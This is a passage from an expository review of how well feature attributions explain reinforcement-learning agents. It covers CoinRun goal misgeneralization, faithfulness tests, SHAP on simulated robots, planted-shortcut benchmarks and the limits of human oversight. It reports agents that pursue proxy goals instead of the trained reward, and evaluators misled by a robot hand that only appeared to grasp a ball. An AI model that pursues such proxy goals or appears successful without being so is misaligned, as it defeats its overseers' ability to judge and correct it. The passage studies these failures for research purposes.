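In 2020, researchers published an attribution study of one CoinRun agent. They had trained it for about two billion time steps, and it failed roughly one level in 200. Like the driving agent, it had an actor and a critic, and the study concentrated on the critic's estimate of future reward. The researchers attributed this estimate to patterns of activity in a middle layer of the network rather than to pixels. Several patterns corresponded to recognisable objects, including buzzsaws, enemies and coins. Coins tended to raise the estimate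 and hazards to lower it. At one point the estimated chance of success jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single time step. The researchers traced the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that the network had apparently mistaken for a coin.

They tested part of this account by editing the network's weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, the share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, and its other failures hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised losses to those enemies from 0.16 to 4.69 per cent. These are good tests of faithfulness, although the first edit was incomplete. When the researchers made the buzzsaws themselves invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.2 per cent of levels to them, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The researchers did not make a similar edit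 for the coin, so their account of an agent that avoids hazards and seeks coins had experimental support only for the part about hazards.

The same researchers trained further agents on smaller sets of levels. Two of the researchers then judged what share of each agent's patterns were interpretable, partly by whether the attributions made sense. Agents trained on 100 levels were rated from about 4 to 53 per cent and completed fewer than two-thirds of new levels. Agents trained on 100,000 levels were rated from 70 to 96 per cent and completed more than 99 per cent of new levels. The judges could sometimes guess which kind of agent they were rating, so the figures are only illustrative. They suggest that plausible attributions can accompany success on new layouts, although every new layout still had the coin at the end.

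Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own agents on a slightly different version of CoinRun, for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the hazards competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The published 2020 agent did the same when the researchers tested it in levels with a moved coin.

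Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: in changed conditions, an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. Their formal definition compares two ways of accounting for the agent's path τ through the environment:

p_goal(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_rule(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum covers possible goals R, and the second covers fixed rules d that map observations to actions without any goal. η is the prior probability of each goal or rule. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_goal is larger than p_rule on average. In a small grid world, this calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that simulated paths to the goal's old location were goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that imitated an agent that had only memorised a route. The researchers acknowledge that the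 calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

*HackAtari* presents CoinRun and Pong as examples of goal misgeneralization. The term seems to fit CoinRun better, since the CoinRun agents went competently to the wrong place, whereas the Pong agents mostly lost the ability to play when the opponent's paddle was hidden.

The CoinRun agents may not have ignored the coin entirely. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible, and their agents missed it less often than that. When the coin was placed randomly in only 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it in the test levels.

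Attribution analyses of agents in levels with a moved coin gave less definite results. The team first applied the 2020 tools to these levels and found that the coin generally no longer received positive credit. Coins also no longer had a single pattern of their own, but appeared in several, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. For the 2022 paper, the team drew gradient maps of the critic's estimate. These gave large attributions to the wall at the end of the level, in both the original and the changed game, and occasionally to the coin, enemies and buzzsaws. The signs were hard to interpret, since a buzzsaw sometimes appeared to raise the estimate, so the researchers considered only the size of each attribution. They concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but the coin might still matter somewhat.

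The researchers learned more by directly comparing the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. For this critic, an attribution that gave the coin substantial credit would have been plausible but unfaithful. This doesn't show that the 2020 maps were unfaithful, because they came from a different network, whose critic may well have responded to a coin beside a wall.

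Even a faithful explanation of the critic would have misdescribed the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. The critic had learned to value the wall, and its estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of it. The agent still passed through the wall in all 114 cases, because the actor had learned to move right.

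### Knowing what to change

In both games, the researchers exposed the shortcut by changing the environment, and they knew what to change because they knew how the game should be played. A Pong player has to hit the ball but should not need the opponent's paddle to find it. CoinRun rewards the agent for getting the coin, so the coin's position should matter more than the end of the level. The same knowledge let the researchers count the new behaviour as a failure. Someone who didn't know about the coin might have watched the CoinRun agent run skilfully to the end of each level and thought it was playing perfectly.

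Another of Langosco and colleagues' examples is also easy to judge because the rules are known. Their agent had to collect keys to open chests, and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was valuable. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. An attribution that credited the keys would have looked plausible in the training mazes, because a sound agent needs keys too.

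In another of their mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which shows that colour mattered more than shape. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to find yellow things or lines, and the training reward was the same for both. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of this maze and concluded that the agents had learned to detect the target through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining with the same procedure but a different random seed could change an agent's preference, so a faithful explanation of one agent may be wrong about another.

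## Why attributions are harder to check in complex tasks

Researchers could judge the Pong and CoinRun agents because they knew how those games should be played. Without such knowledge, a common way of checking attributions stops working. The argument has four steps:

1. People often judge an attribution by comparing it with expected reasons.
2. The comparison needs someone who can say which features should matter in the state at hand.
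3. In a complex task, there may be nobody who can say this.
4. Agreement or surprise then says little about whether the agent is sound.

The argument is about what people can learn from the comparison. An attribution that nobody can check may still be accurate.

In published work, researchers often judge an attribution by whether it matches the reasons they expected. Liessner and colleagues compared their car's SHAP values with ordinary knowledge of driving. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) measured how closely an agent's saliency maps matched human eye movements, which it treated as the ground truth. But an agent may play well using parts of the screen that people rarely look at, so a poor match could mean either that the map is wrong or that the agent plays differently from people. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* found that the explanations researchers drew from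 saliency maps were often unfalsifiable and could be highly subjective.

Even on easy tasks, people have only a rough idea of what an agent's reasons should be. A driver could say that a high speed limit should push the car towards accelerating, but not whether its attribution should be 1.45 or 0.9. People can therefore use their expectations to check the signs of the attributions and perhaps their order, but not their sizes.

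### What makes expected reasons hard to state

Attributions are harder to check when many features interact. *An alternative to the black box*, which develops human-readable scheduling strategies, cites psychological research suggesting that people can't follow the logic of problems with more than four variables. It therefore limits its decision trees to three variables beyond the first and mostly uses yes-or-no questions. *The Flatland Fallacy* likewise describes people's inability to reason in more than a few dimensions. Four can't be a strict limit on the number of inputs, since a person could follow the Mastermind position with 36 features, where a few guesses settled most of the code. Checking becomes difficult when the right response to one feature depends on many others. Thirty-six features form 630 pairs and 7,140 triples, and no one has expectations about most of them.

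Attributions are also hard to check because good agents can rely on different features. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) computed an optimal policy for a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They then trained 100 neural networks to copy it, changing only the random seed. A model checker, which computes every state a policy can reach and the probability of reaching it, showed that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. Yet gradient-based attributions ranked the taxi's ten features differently across networks. The second-ranked feature was fuel for some networks and one of the taxi's coordinates for others.

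The rankings also look strange. In all 21 that Gross and colleagues published, the top feature is a flag called "done", which presumably marks the end of a run. The passenger's location and destination never rank higher than sixth. Few people would expect that order, but these networks always deliver passengers to their randomly chosen destinations. The method may explain some of the strangeness, since a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, but the taxi's features are whole numbers.

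The networks' hidden differences affected their performance when Gross and colleagues required seven jobs instead of five. Five networks that had behaved identically then succeeded with probabilities of 1, 0.94, 0.18, 0 and 0. Gross and colleagues call explanations in this situation "underdetermined" and leave open whether an attribution could predict which networks will fail. In a harder task than driving a taxi on a grid, good agents may also differ in their visible strategies, and a person who knows one good strategy could wrongly reject an agent that uses another.

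Delayed effects make attributions even harder to check. The taxi's fuel level may matter to its next move only because a detour now would leave the tank empty dozens of moves later. To say how much fuel should matter in a given state, a person would have to plan the rest of the trip. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that individual feature contributions may suit the single-step decisions of supervised learning, where they are easy to interpret. Similarly, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) says that recent frameworks for assessing explanations mainly target attributions in static supervised learning and don't carry over directly to agents in changing environments.

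The last difficulty is that some agents are better at the task than any person. Huber notes in a doctoral dissertation that an agent's strategy may deviate from human expectations even if it is optimal for the reward. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) model a person's evaluation of an AI system's behaviour as a sum over high-level properties of that behaviour, each weighted by how much the person values it. The person can only use the properties they believe are present, and these beliefs can be wrong for two reasons. Sometimes the person sees too little, as when evaluators watching a video thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. In other cases the person sees everything and still can't judge, as with a proof they are not competent to check. A better camera would have helped only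 in the first case. Working out what reasons to expect from a superhuman agent seems closer to checking the proof, although people can sometimes learn, as chess grandmasters did when researchers taught them concepts taken from a stronger program.

### A robot that steers by laser

Even when people find a task easy, they may not have expected reasons to check an attribution against. In *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) trained an agent in simulation to drive a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The robot senses its surroundings with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. Neighbouring beams often hit the same object, so the network's first layer combines nearby readings before later layers compute the action. Remman and Lekkas calculated a SHAP value for each reading and coloured the laser points accordingly.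 To make the picture clearer, they also grouped nearby points into clusters and showed each cluster's average.

Many of the results made sense, such as an obstacle on the left pushing the robot to turn right, and the reverse. But the agent had also learned to use information that Remman and Lekkas describe as not human-interpretable, and the SHAP values varied a lot with small changes in the readings. They hypothesise that the policy had overfitted to its training map, so that it partly recognised where it was instead of avoiding obstacles. They suggest that training in randomised environments might improve both obstacle avoidance and the readability of the SHAP values.

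Overfitting is a reasonable guess, but the SHAP values can't confirm it, because an agent that hasn't overfit might also use a distant wall to work out its position. The sharp changes could reflect a policy that switches abruptly between turning left and turning right, or they could come from SHAP itself, if it fills in missing readings in a way that produces scans no room could generate. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) points out that human evaluation can't distinguish a network that reasons unintuitively from an attribution method that gives unintuitive results. Averaging within clusters makes the attributions easier to read, but values of opposite sign can cancel.

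Almost anyone could steer a robot around a chair, but people have no view on how one particular distance reading should affect the steering. Grouping readings into objects helps. In *Immersive Explainability* (2025), 24 participants ranked the objects in a scene by their importance to a navigating robot, and projecting the attributions onto whole objects significantly improved non-experts' understanding of the robot. Still, knowing which objects a robot weighs most heavily does not tell people whether those priorities are right.

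### How much a match is worth

An invented example shows how the value of a comparison depends on the quality of the expected reasons. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.5 that an agent is sound. On a simple task, the attribution matches the expected reasons for 90 per cent of sound agents and 20 per cent of unsound ones. After a match, Bayes' rule gives

P(sound | match) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

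On a complex task, suppose the figures are 50 and 45 per cent.

| Invented example | Match if sound | Match if unsound | P(sound) after a match | P(sound) after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple task | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Complex task | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

On the complex task, neither result moves the person's confidence far from 0.5. The person would need 15 independent matches to pass the 0.82 that a single match gave on the simple task. Real matches would rarely be independent, because the same person would be applying the same expectations to the same agent.

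Mistaken expectations about an agent's reasons can bring the match rates of sound and unsound agents closer together, because sound agents often fail to match them. Vague expectations can do the same, because almost any attribution matches them, including those of unsound agents. For example, no LiDAR attribution could contradict the expectation that "the robot should attend to its surroundings", since every LiDAR reading measures the surroundings.

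### Testing faithfulness without expected reasons

A researcher can test whether an attribution is faithful without a human reference or any idea of how to play the game. The argument that attributions are harder to check in complex tasks is therefore much weaker for faithfulness.

The tests require well-chosen interventions. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a common test for image classifiers that keeps the pixels an explanation selects, randomises the rest and checks whether the classifier gives the same answer. When researchers used an optimiser to find the smallest set of pixels that preserved the answer "bird", the selected pixels formed the outline of a new bird's head that was not in the photograph. The explanation scored well because the test used unrealistic images. To avoid this, researchers need to know which inputs are realistic, but that is easier to learn than which features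 should matter. For example, they can learn what real scans look like from recordings of a robot's sensors.

Faithfulness tests do not show whether an agent's reasoning is sound. A perfectly faithful attribution for the TurtleBot3 could establish that a certain wall affects its steering, but not whether the wall is a useful landmark or a shortcut. The attribution would therefore still not be enough to decide whether to trust the agent.

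### Planting a known answer

Researchers can also create the missing reference by building a fault into a model and checking whether an attribution reveals it, as Greydanus and colleagues did with their hint pixels. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) developed a careful version of this test for text classifiers, such as models that label film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted invented words into copies of existing texts and labelled each copy according to those words. In the simplest case, one word meant "positive" and another "negative". In a harder case, both words appeared and their order determined the label. The added texts made each dataset 20 per cent larger.

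The models had learned the shortcut. On test texts where only the planted words predicted the label, they scored at least 99.7 per cent, while models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent, which is chance. The planted words therefore had to be the most important ones, and a faithful attribution should rank them at the top. Some of the most popular attribution methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while one that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for the language model BERT. In an ordinary film review, one method ranked the word "eastwood" highest and two others ranked it lowest, so a developer could not clearly tell from these rankings whether the model had learned to rely on famous names.

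Tests with a planted answer can also show that a model's attributions look right while the model still relies on a shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained image classifiers to recognise the clothing. They added shortcuts that matched the correct label in up to 95 per cent of the training images: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a colour cast over the whole image. They then tried training methods meant to direct the classifiers towards the clothing. Methods that constrained the attributions increased the share of importance falling on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but when the shortcut stopped predicting the label, accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points on average. Methods that changed the training images, such as showing the clothing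 alone, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These methods worked less well against the colour cast, because the clothing itself carries the colour. If developers train a model to produce plausible attributions, unsound models will match the expected reasons more often, so a match will be weaker evidence that the model is sound, even on a simple task.

Such results may not transfer well to agents. The text and image classifiers make one decision per input, and their planted cues are mostly visible in a single place, whereas an agent's shortcut may be a pattern of behavior spread over hundreds of steps. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words, and a heat map over one video frame seems no better suited to showing a pattern of behavior.

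Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a benchmark made for reinforcement learning, called EvalXRL. They would break agents on purpose, for example by making a data centre's temperature sensor read 5°C too high, or by training a treasure-hunting agent with a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. An AI coding agent would then use an explanation method to find and repair the fault. The score is

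(performance after repair − performance when broken) / (performance of an intact agent − performance when broken)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. An explanation method gets credit only for improving on what the coding agent achieves without one. Nobody has to say which features should matter, because the reward measures whether the repair worked. EvalXRL has no results yet. Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make some repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. They also warn that success on their hand-designed faults is evidence about those faults, not about the ones that occur in deployed systems.

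People who inspect a real agent don't know what fault to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) planted false cues in image data and tested whether explanations would reveal them to a user who didn't know what they were. The methods were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes indicated that a model depended on a false cue when it did not. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect unknown cues. It compares explanations of models that learned a false cue with explanations of models that did not, but someone with a single trained agent usually has no clean counterpart to compare it with.

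A benchmark with planted faults lets researchers measure the match rates in the invented example instead of guessing them, but only for the kind of fault that someone planted. The argument therefore no longer holds for familiar faults in similar systems, though most of it still applies to faults that nobody has thought of.

### Asking a solver

In small games, a program can supply knowledge that people lack. Wäldchen and colleagues studied Connect Four, in which players drop coloured pieces into a 42-space grid and try to line up four. They trained agents with the colours of some pieces hidden, so that Shapley values could be computed without unrealistic boards. A perfect solver provided the best moves for an entire game. An agent trained with up to half the colours hidden gave the highest probability to 39 of those 41 moves.

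They then took 500 boards on which this agent had at least 90 per cent confidence in a winning move. The natural reason for such a move is the three pieces that it completes into a line of four. Sampled Shapley values ranked at least two of these pieces in the top three on at least 75 per cent of boards. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, did much better. Shapley values did worse when the calculation included boards with most colours hidden, because the network's choices on those boards were often close to random.

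In the middle of a game, a solver can identify the best move without indicating which pieces make it best. The three reference pieces came from the rules of the game, and the researchers used only boards where a win was one move away. There may also be more than one valid set of pieces. Another explanation method often selected pieces that suggested the correct move for a different reason from the reference line.

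One could define a reference for mid-game positions by changing pieces and using the solver to check whether the best move changes. This would identify the pieces the best move depends on, without a person having to understand why. However, it might penalise an agent for finding the right move by a reliable rule of thumb. Farhadyar and colleagues calculated exact Shapley values for tic-tac-toe and Minesweeper, which researchers can use to check whether an estimate is numerically correct, but not whether a good player would rely on those squares.

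Making an agent easier to check also weakened its play in Connect Four. Against a search program that simulated 1,000 games per move, an agent trained with full information won 94 per cent of its games, while the one trained with up to half the colours hidden won 66 per cent.

Attributions are easier to check when a solver or the rules of the game can establish which features matter. But solvers only work when the game is small enough to solve, or at least the position is close to the end. People mostly want explanations for tasks that no program has solved, and attributions for those tasks remain hard to check.

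### Saying what must not matter

Even when people don't know which inputs an agent should rely on, they can often name some that it shouldn't. For example, a traffic-light controller shouldn't depend on a detector's identification number, and a game-playing agent shouldn't depend on hint pixels. People can name such inputs without knowing a strategy for the task, and for tasks beyond human skill, these may be the only expectations they can check attributions against.

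Even a partial specification can be useful in training. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) trains classifiers to place little importance on shortcut features, both in the training examples and in slightly altered versions of them. Annotating 20 per cent of the training examples was enough to mitigate shortcut learning effectively, and accuracy was on average 6 percentage points higher than with earlier methods. This result is better than the one Dembinsky and colleagues got by constraining attributions, perhaps because of the altered inputs, but the two studies used different data.

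Partial specifications can reveal faults in a finished agent but can't rule them out. If changing a forbidden feature changes the agent's action, the agent has a fault, however complex the task. An agent that passes this test may still rely on a shortcut that nobody thought to forbid. An attribution is a weaker test than changing the feature directly, because conditional Shapley values can credit a feature the agent never uses. Tools that check a policy against stated rules don't need attributions.

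People can be wrong about what to forbid, too. A designer might rule out any dependence on walls far from the robot's path, although a distant wall can be a legitimate landmark. Forbidding dependence on something that will change when the robot is put to use, such as the layout of the training map, is safer. Someone could test for that dependence by running the TurtleBot3 in unfamiliar rooms and counting collisions, without deciding how any single laser reading should affect the agent. People can therefore reject some agents on complex tasks, but a plausible attribution still gives them little reason to approve one.

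## Experiments on the accuracy of attributions for trained agents

Most tests of faithfulness hide an input and check how the agent's behavior changes. For example, a researcher can hide a sensor's reading from a walking robot to find out whether the robot depends on that sensor.

### Deletion, blinding and randomisation

In a deletion test, the researcher removes or alters the highest-ranked features in a single state and measures how much the agent's output changes. If the ranking is faithful, the output should change more than it would for other features. An insertion test starts with every feature hidden and restores the highest-ranked ones first, which should bring the original output back quickly.

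Blinding tests hide a feature from the agent for a whole episode and measure the return. The agent's altered actions lead it into new states, so small errors can build up. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an explanation is usually considered to have higher fidelity the more performance the agent loses without the supposedly critical features.

Both tests must replace the missing feature with something, and Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, warn that crude masking can produce states unlike any in training. A large drop in performance may then come from the unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of the feature. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this concern in its definition of faithfulness, which requires the model to have been trained on inputs altered in the same ways as in the test. Most tests on ordinary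 agents fail this condition. The EXPOSURE agents, which trained with randomly missing features, would be more likely to meet it.

In a randomisation test, the researcher replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, often one layer at a time, and recomputes the attribution. If the attribution hardly changes, it can't be describing what the network learned. Julius Adebayo and others introduced this test for image classifiers in 2018, and only two of the methods they tried passed fully, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). They also trained networks on images with random labels. Many methods still produced sensible-looking maps for these networks, even though the networks could do no better than guess.

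An attribution can pass a randomisation test, which checks whether it depends on the network's weights, and still be wrong about what those weights do. The result also depends partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) constructed tasks on which two gradient methods, plain backpropagation and a variant called guided backpropagation, did equally well on a modified version of the test. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) therefore warns against relying on randomisation alone to compare methods. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) found that most of the saliency methods it examined passed a randomisation test, but none did well on every version of an insertion test.

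### Six simulated control tasks

*Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, 2024) compared SHAP values with the results of blinding on six tasks. In LunarLander, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it safely. In the other five, the agent moves a simulated robot forward as fast as possible by applying torques to its joints. The features include positions, angles and velocities, and an action consists of two to eight numbers.

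For each trained agent, they computed SHAP values in 1,000 states. A feature gets a separate value for every component of the action, so they combined these into one importance score:

Iⱼ = (1/A) Σₐ ( mean of |φⱼ,ₐ| ) / σₐ

A is the number of action components, φⱼ,ₐ is the SHAP value of feature j for component a, and the mean runs over the 1,000 states. The absolute values keep positive and negative influences from cancelling, and dividing by σₐ, the standard deviation of component a, keeps components with a wide range from dominating the score.

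They then hid each feature in turn for 100 episodes, giving the agent the feature's average value instead of the real reading. If the importance scores are a good guide to performance, hiding features with higher scores should lead to lower returns, so the scores and returns should have a strong negative correlation.

| Task | Features | Action components | Return with all features | Correlation of importance with blinded return |
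|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 354 | −0.91 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 | 279 | −0.83 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 4,470 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | 5,967 | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 12,098 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 3,660 | −0.04 |

Importance accounts for about 83 per cent of the variation in blinded returns in Swimmer, 31 per cent in Ant and almost none in Hopper. Engelhardt and colleagues consider SHAP a valuable tool because most of the tasks showed a clear correlation. But they advise caution because, in the larger tasks, many features with low scores reduced returns more when hidden than features with high scores did.

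They watched recordings of the episodes in which hiding a low-scoring feature did great damage. Each time, the robot failed catastrophically, either by falling over, as when the ant landed on its back, or by leaving the range of states that the simulator permits, which ended the episode. The hidden features were apparently crucial for keeping the robot safe, even though they had little influence on its average action. One plausible reason is that the SHAP values came from normal episodes, in which a robot that walks well is seldom close to falling.

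Hopper, a one-legged robot, is the extreme case. Hiding any of its 11 features caused almost the same drastic loss, which left very little variation for the importance scores to predict. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation helps to explain why. By default, an episode ends as soon as the robot's height drops below 0.7 metres or its torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. The robot earns a reward for every step it stays within those limits, so if it falls early, it misses most of the return.

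To test whether hopping requires all 11 features, Engelhardt and colleagues trained new agents that each lacked one feature from the start. None matched the original agent's return of 3,660, but all reached about 3,000 or more except those without the thigh angle, the torso angle or the foot's angular velocity. So most of the features were crucial to the original agent but not to the task. The retraining results are useful for deciding which sensors to leave off a new robot, and the blinding results for judging how a sensor failure would affect an existing one.

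Hiding features one at a time also misses backups, which are features that can stand in for each other. Engelhardt and colleagues found that hiding several features together often caused a complete breakdown, even when hiding each one alone did little harm. In the traffic light example, the light and the pedestrian feature are backups under the conditional choice, since either one reveals the other. Hiding each one alone would therefore suggest that neither matters, whereas their Shapley values give them equal credit.

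Average returns can also hide the effects of blinding. When the Swimmer agent couldn't see the angle of its front tip, some episodes went very well and others very badly, and the average return described neither kind. The agent still received the tip's angular velocity, but that is zero whenever the tip reaches its furthest point on either side, so the agent had to guess which side the tip was on. It swam normally if it guessed correctly and came to a standstill if it didn't.

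Imprecise SHAP values are unlikely to have caused the mismatches. KernelSHAP fills in missing features from a set of recorded states, called background data. Engelhardt and colleagues varied the size of this set from 1 to 100 states and measured the error relative to SHAP values computed with 1,000 states. With random sampling, the error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of states, and five states were enough to bring it well below the typical spread of the SHAP values. In most tasks, clustering the recorded states and using the cluster centres reduced the error further. With 100 background states in LunarLander, the paper's fitted curves give an error of about 0.05 standard deviations of the action for sampling and 0.01 for clustering. Clustering took at most tens of seconds, whereas computing the SHAP values took hours in the larger tasks.

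This result is useful to anyone with limited compute, but it concerns only precision because the reference values came from the same marginal procedure.

Engelhardt and colleagues also warn that changes in SHAP values over time can be misread. In Swimmer, the SHAP value of the tip's sideways velocity for one joint was large and positive until about the tenth step, then large and negative. The action itself had also switched from positive to negative, and the feature contributed strongly in the same direction as the action throughout. The change of sign therefore did not mean that the feature's role had suddenly changed.

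### Complexity and fragility

The two tasks with the fewest features have the strongest correlations, which fits the idea that attributions become less accurate as tasks become more complex. But six tasks are too few to establish this. The rank correlation between the number of features and the strength of the match is about −0.53, and chance alone would often produce one that strong with so few tasks.

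The individual correlations are also uncertain, since each is based on only 8 to 27 features. The usual approximation gives 95 per cent intervals of −0.97 to −0.30 for LunarLander, −0.77 to −0.22 for Ant, and −0.62 to 0.58 for Hopper. The LunarLander and Ant intervals overlap so much that the difference between those two tasks could be due to chance.

Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that fragility matters, meaning how easily a small change in the actions causes a sudden, irreversible failure. Hopper is fragile, whereas Swimmer cannot fall over. Since Hopper has only 11 features, fragility would explain its result much better than size does. But fragility doesn't explain why the match was somewhat weaker in HalfCheetah than in Walker2d. Both have 17 features and six action components. Walker2d's two-legged robot can fall, while according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation,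 a HalfCheetah episode never ends early. Engelhardt and colleagues also suggest that SHAP may handle interactions between features poorly, and they leave the causes to future research.

Some of the mismatch may come from the blinding. An agent that receives a constant joint angle but a changing angular velocity for the same joint gets contradictory inputs that its training did not prepare it for. If larger tasks have more interdependent features, blinding could become less reliable there even if the attributions stayed equally accurate. Retraining without the feature removes the contradiction but produces a different agent, so neither experiment is a perfect check on the original agent's attributions.

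The comparison also mixes behaviour with outcomes, which SVERL distinguishes, because the importance scores measure influence on actions and the blinding measures an effect on return. Like the road sign at the first junction, a feature can determine the action without affecting the return. A feature can also have a large effect on the return by changing the action only slightly when the robot is about to fall. Even perfectly accurate SHAP values for actions could therefore correlate weakly with the effect on return. Engelhardt and colleagues mention that they could have computed Shapley values for the return itself, but this would have required more computation.

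In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) compared two ways of ranking the inputs to a policy that moves a simulated robot arm using two camera views, the robot's own position readings and a written instruction. The policy wasn't trained with reinforcement learning, but its actions affect its later observations, as a reinforcement learning agent's do. For each of 30 tasks, they divided a successful run into phases and treated each type of input in each phase as one unit. They ranked the units by how much replacing them changed the immediate action, and separately by their Shapley values for completing the task, which they estimated by rerunning the task with different combinations of units replaced.

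Kim and Park then replaced the top one to five units in each ranking and measured the loss of task success. The ranking based on success scored 0.81, the ranking based on immediate actions 0.67, and a random ranking 0.28. The test favoured the success-based ranking because both used task success as their measure, but influence on the action still predicted the outcome much better than chance. A simpler ranking, made by replacing one unit at a time and recording the loss of success, scored 0.78, so computing Shapley values made no clear difference on this test.

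Kim and Park also found backups like those in the control tasks. In pairs of inputs from different phases that seemed to substitute for each other, replacing the earlier input raised the average contribution of the later one from 0.025 to 0.082. How much an input matters can thus depend on earlier failures in the same run.

### Planning delivery routes

Attributions can pass a faithfulness test and still give conflicting explanations of why an agent acted. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) studied neural networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers. Each network chooses one stop at a time and may have to respect the vehicle's capacity, customers' time windows and a limit on distance. Afifi compared six types of solver. Half could choose only customers that satisfied every constraint, and the other half could break constraints during training, with a penalty in the reward.

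Afifi used three gradient-based attribution methods to explain each of the solver's choices and added up the attributions for each node (a customer or the depot). Changing the node with the highest total altered the solver's next choice in 46 to 52 per cent of steps. Changing the top five nodes raised this only slightly, to between 47 and 56 per cent. The top node therefore mattered to many decisions, but the solver's choice stayed the same about half of the time.

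For comparison, Afifi repeated the test on networks with random weights. Changing the top node altered 27 per cent of choices for the simplest network design and 12 to 14 per cent for two designs that represent the customers as a graph. Training clearly made a difference, though a smaller one for the simplest design, and Afifi concludes that part of that design's attributions reflects its architecture rather than anything it learned. Afifi did not compare the top node with randomly chosen nodes in the trained networks. It is therefore hard to say how much of the effect depends on the attribution picking the right node, since changing almost any nearby customer might alter a close decision.

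The three attribution methods were almost equally faithful, with rates of altered choices within 2 percentage points of one another on average, but they gave credit to different kinds of feature. For the simplest design, the plain gradient gave about 60 per cent of the credit to capacity and demand, while integrated gradients gave its largest share, over 40 per cent, to time windows. DeepLIFT gave the most credit to a group that included the solver's record of the route so far. A dispatcher who asked why the van was going to a certain customer next could therefore get three different answers with similar faithfulness scores.

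The deletion test could not have shown which answer was right, because it changed whole nodes, and each node combines a customer's location, demand and time window. Two methods can agree that a customer matters but disagree about which of these features matters, and changing all three at once doesn't distinguish between the methods. A test of the dispatcher's question would have to change only the time window.

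When Afifi trained the same type of solver from different random seeds, the top-ranked node was the same in only about half of the comparisons, while the dominant kind of feature was the same in 63 to 99 per cent, depending on the type of solver. Of the two, however, only the dominant kind of feature changed with the attribution method.

### When faithfulness criteria disagree

Faithfulness can be scored in more than one way, even for a fixed model and a fixed decision. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three common criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

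- Infidelity compares the attributions with the changes in output that follow from altering the input. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency measures how much the output falls when only the top-ranked features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness measures how much the output falls when the top-ranked features are removed. Higher is better.

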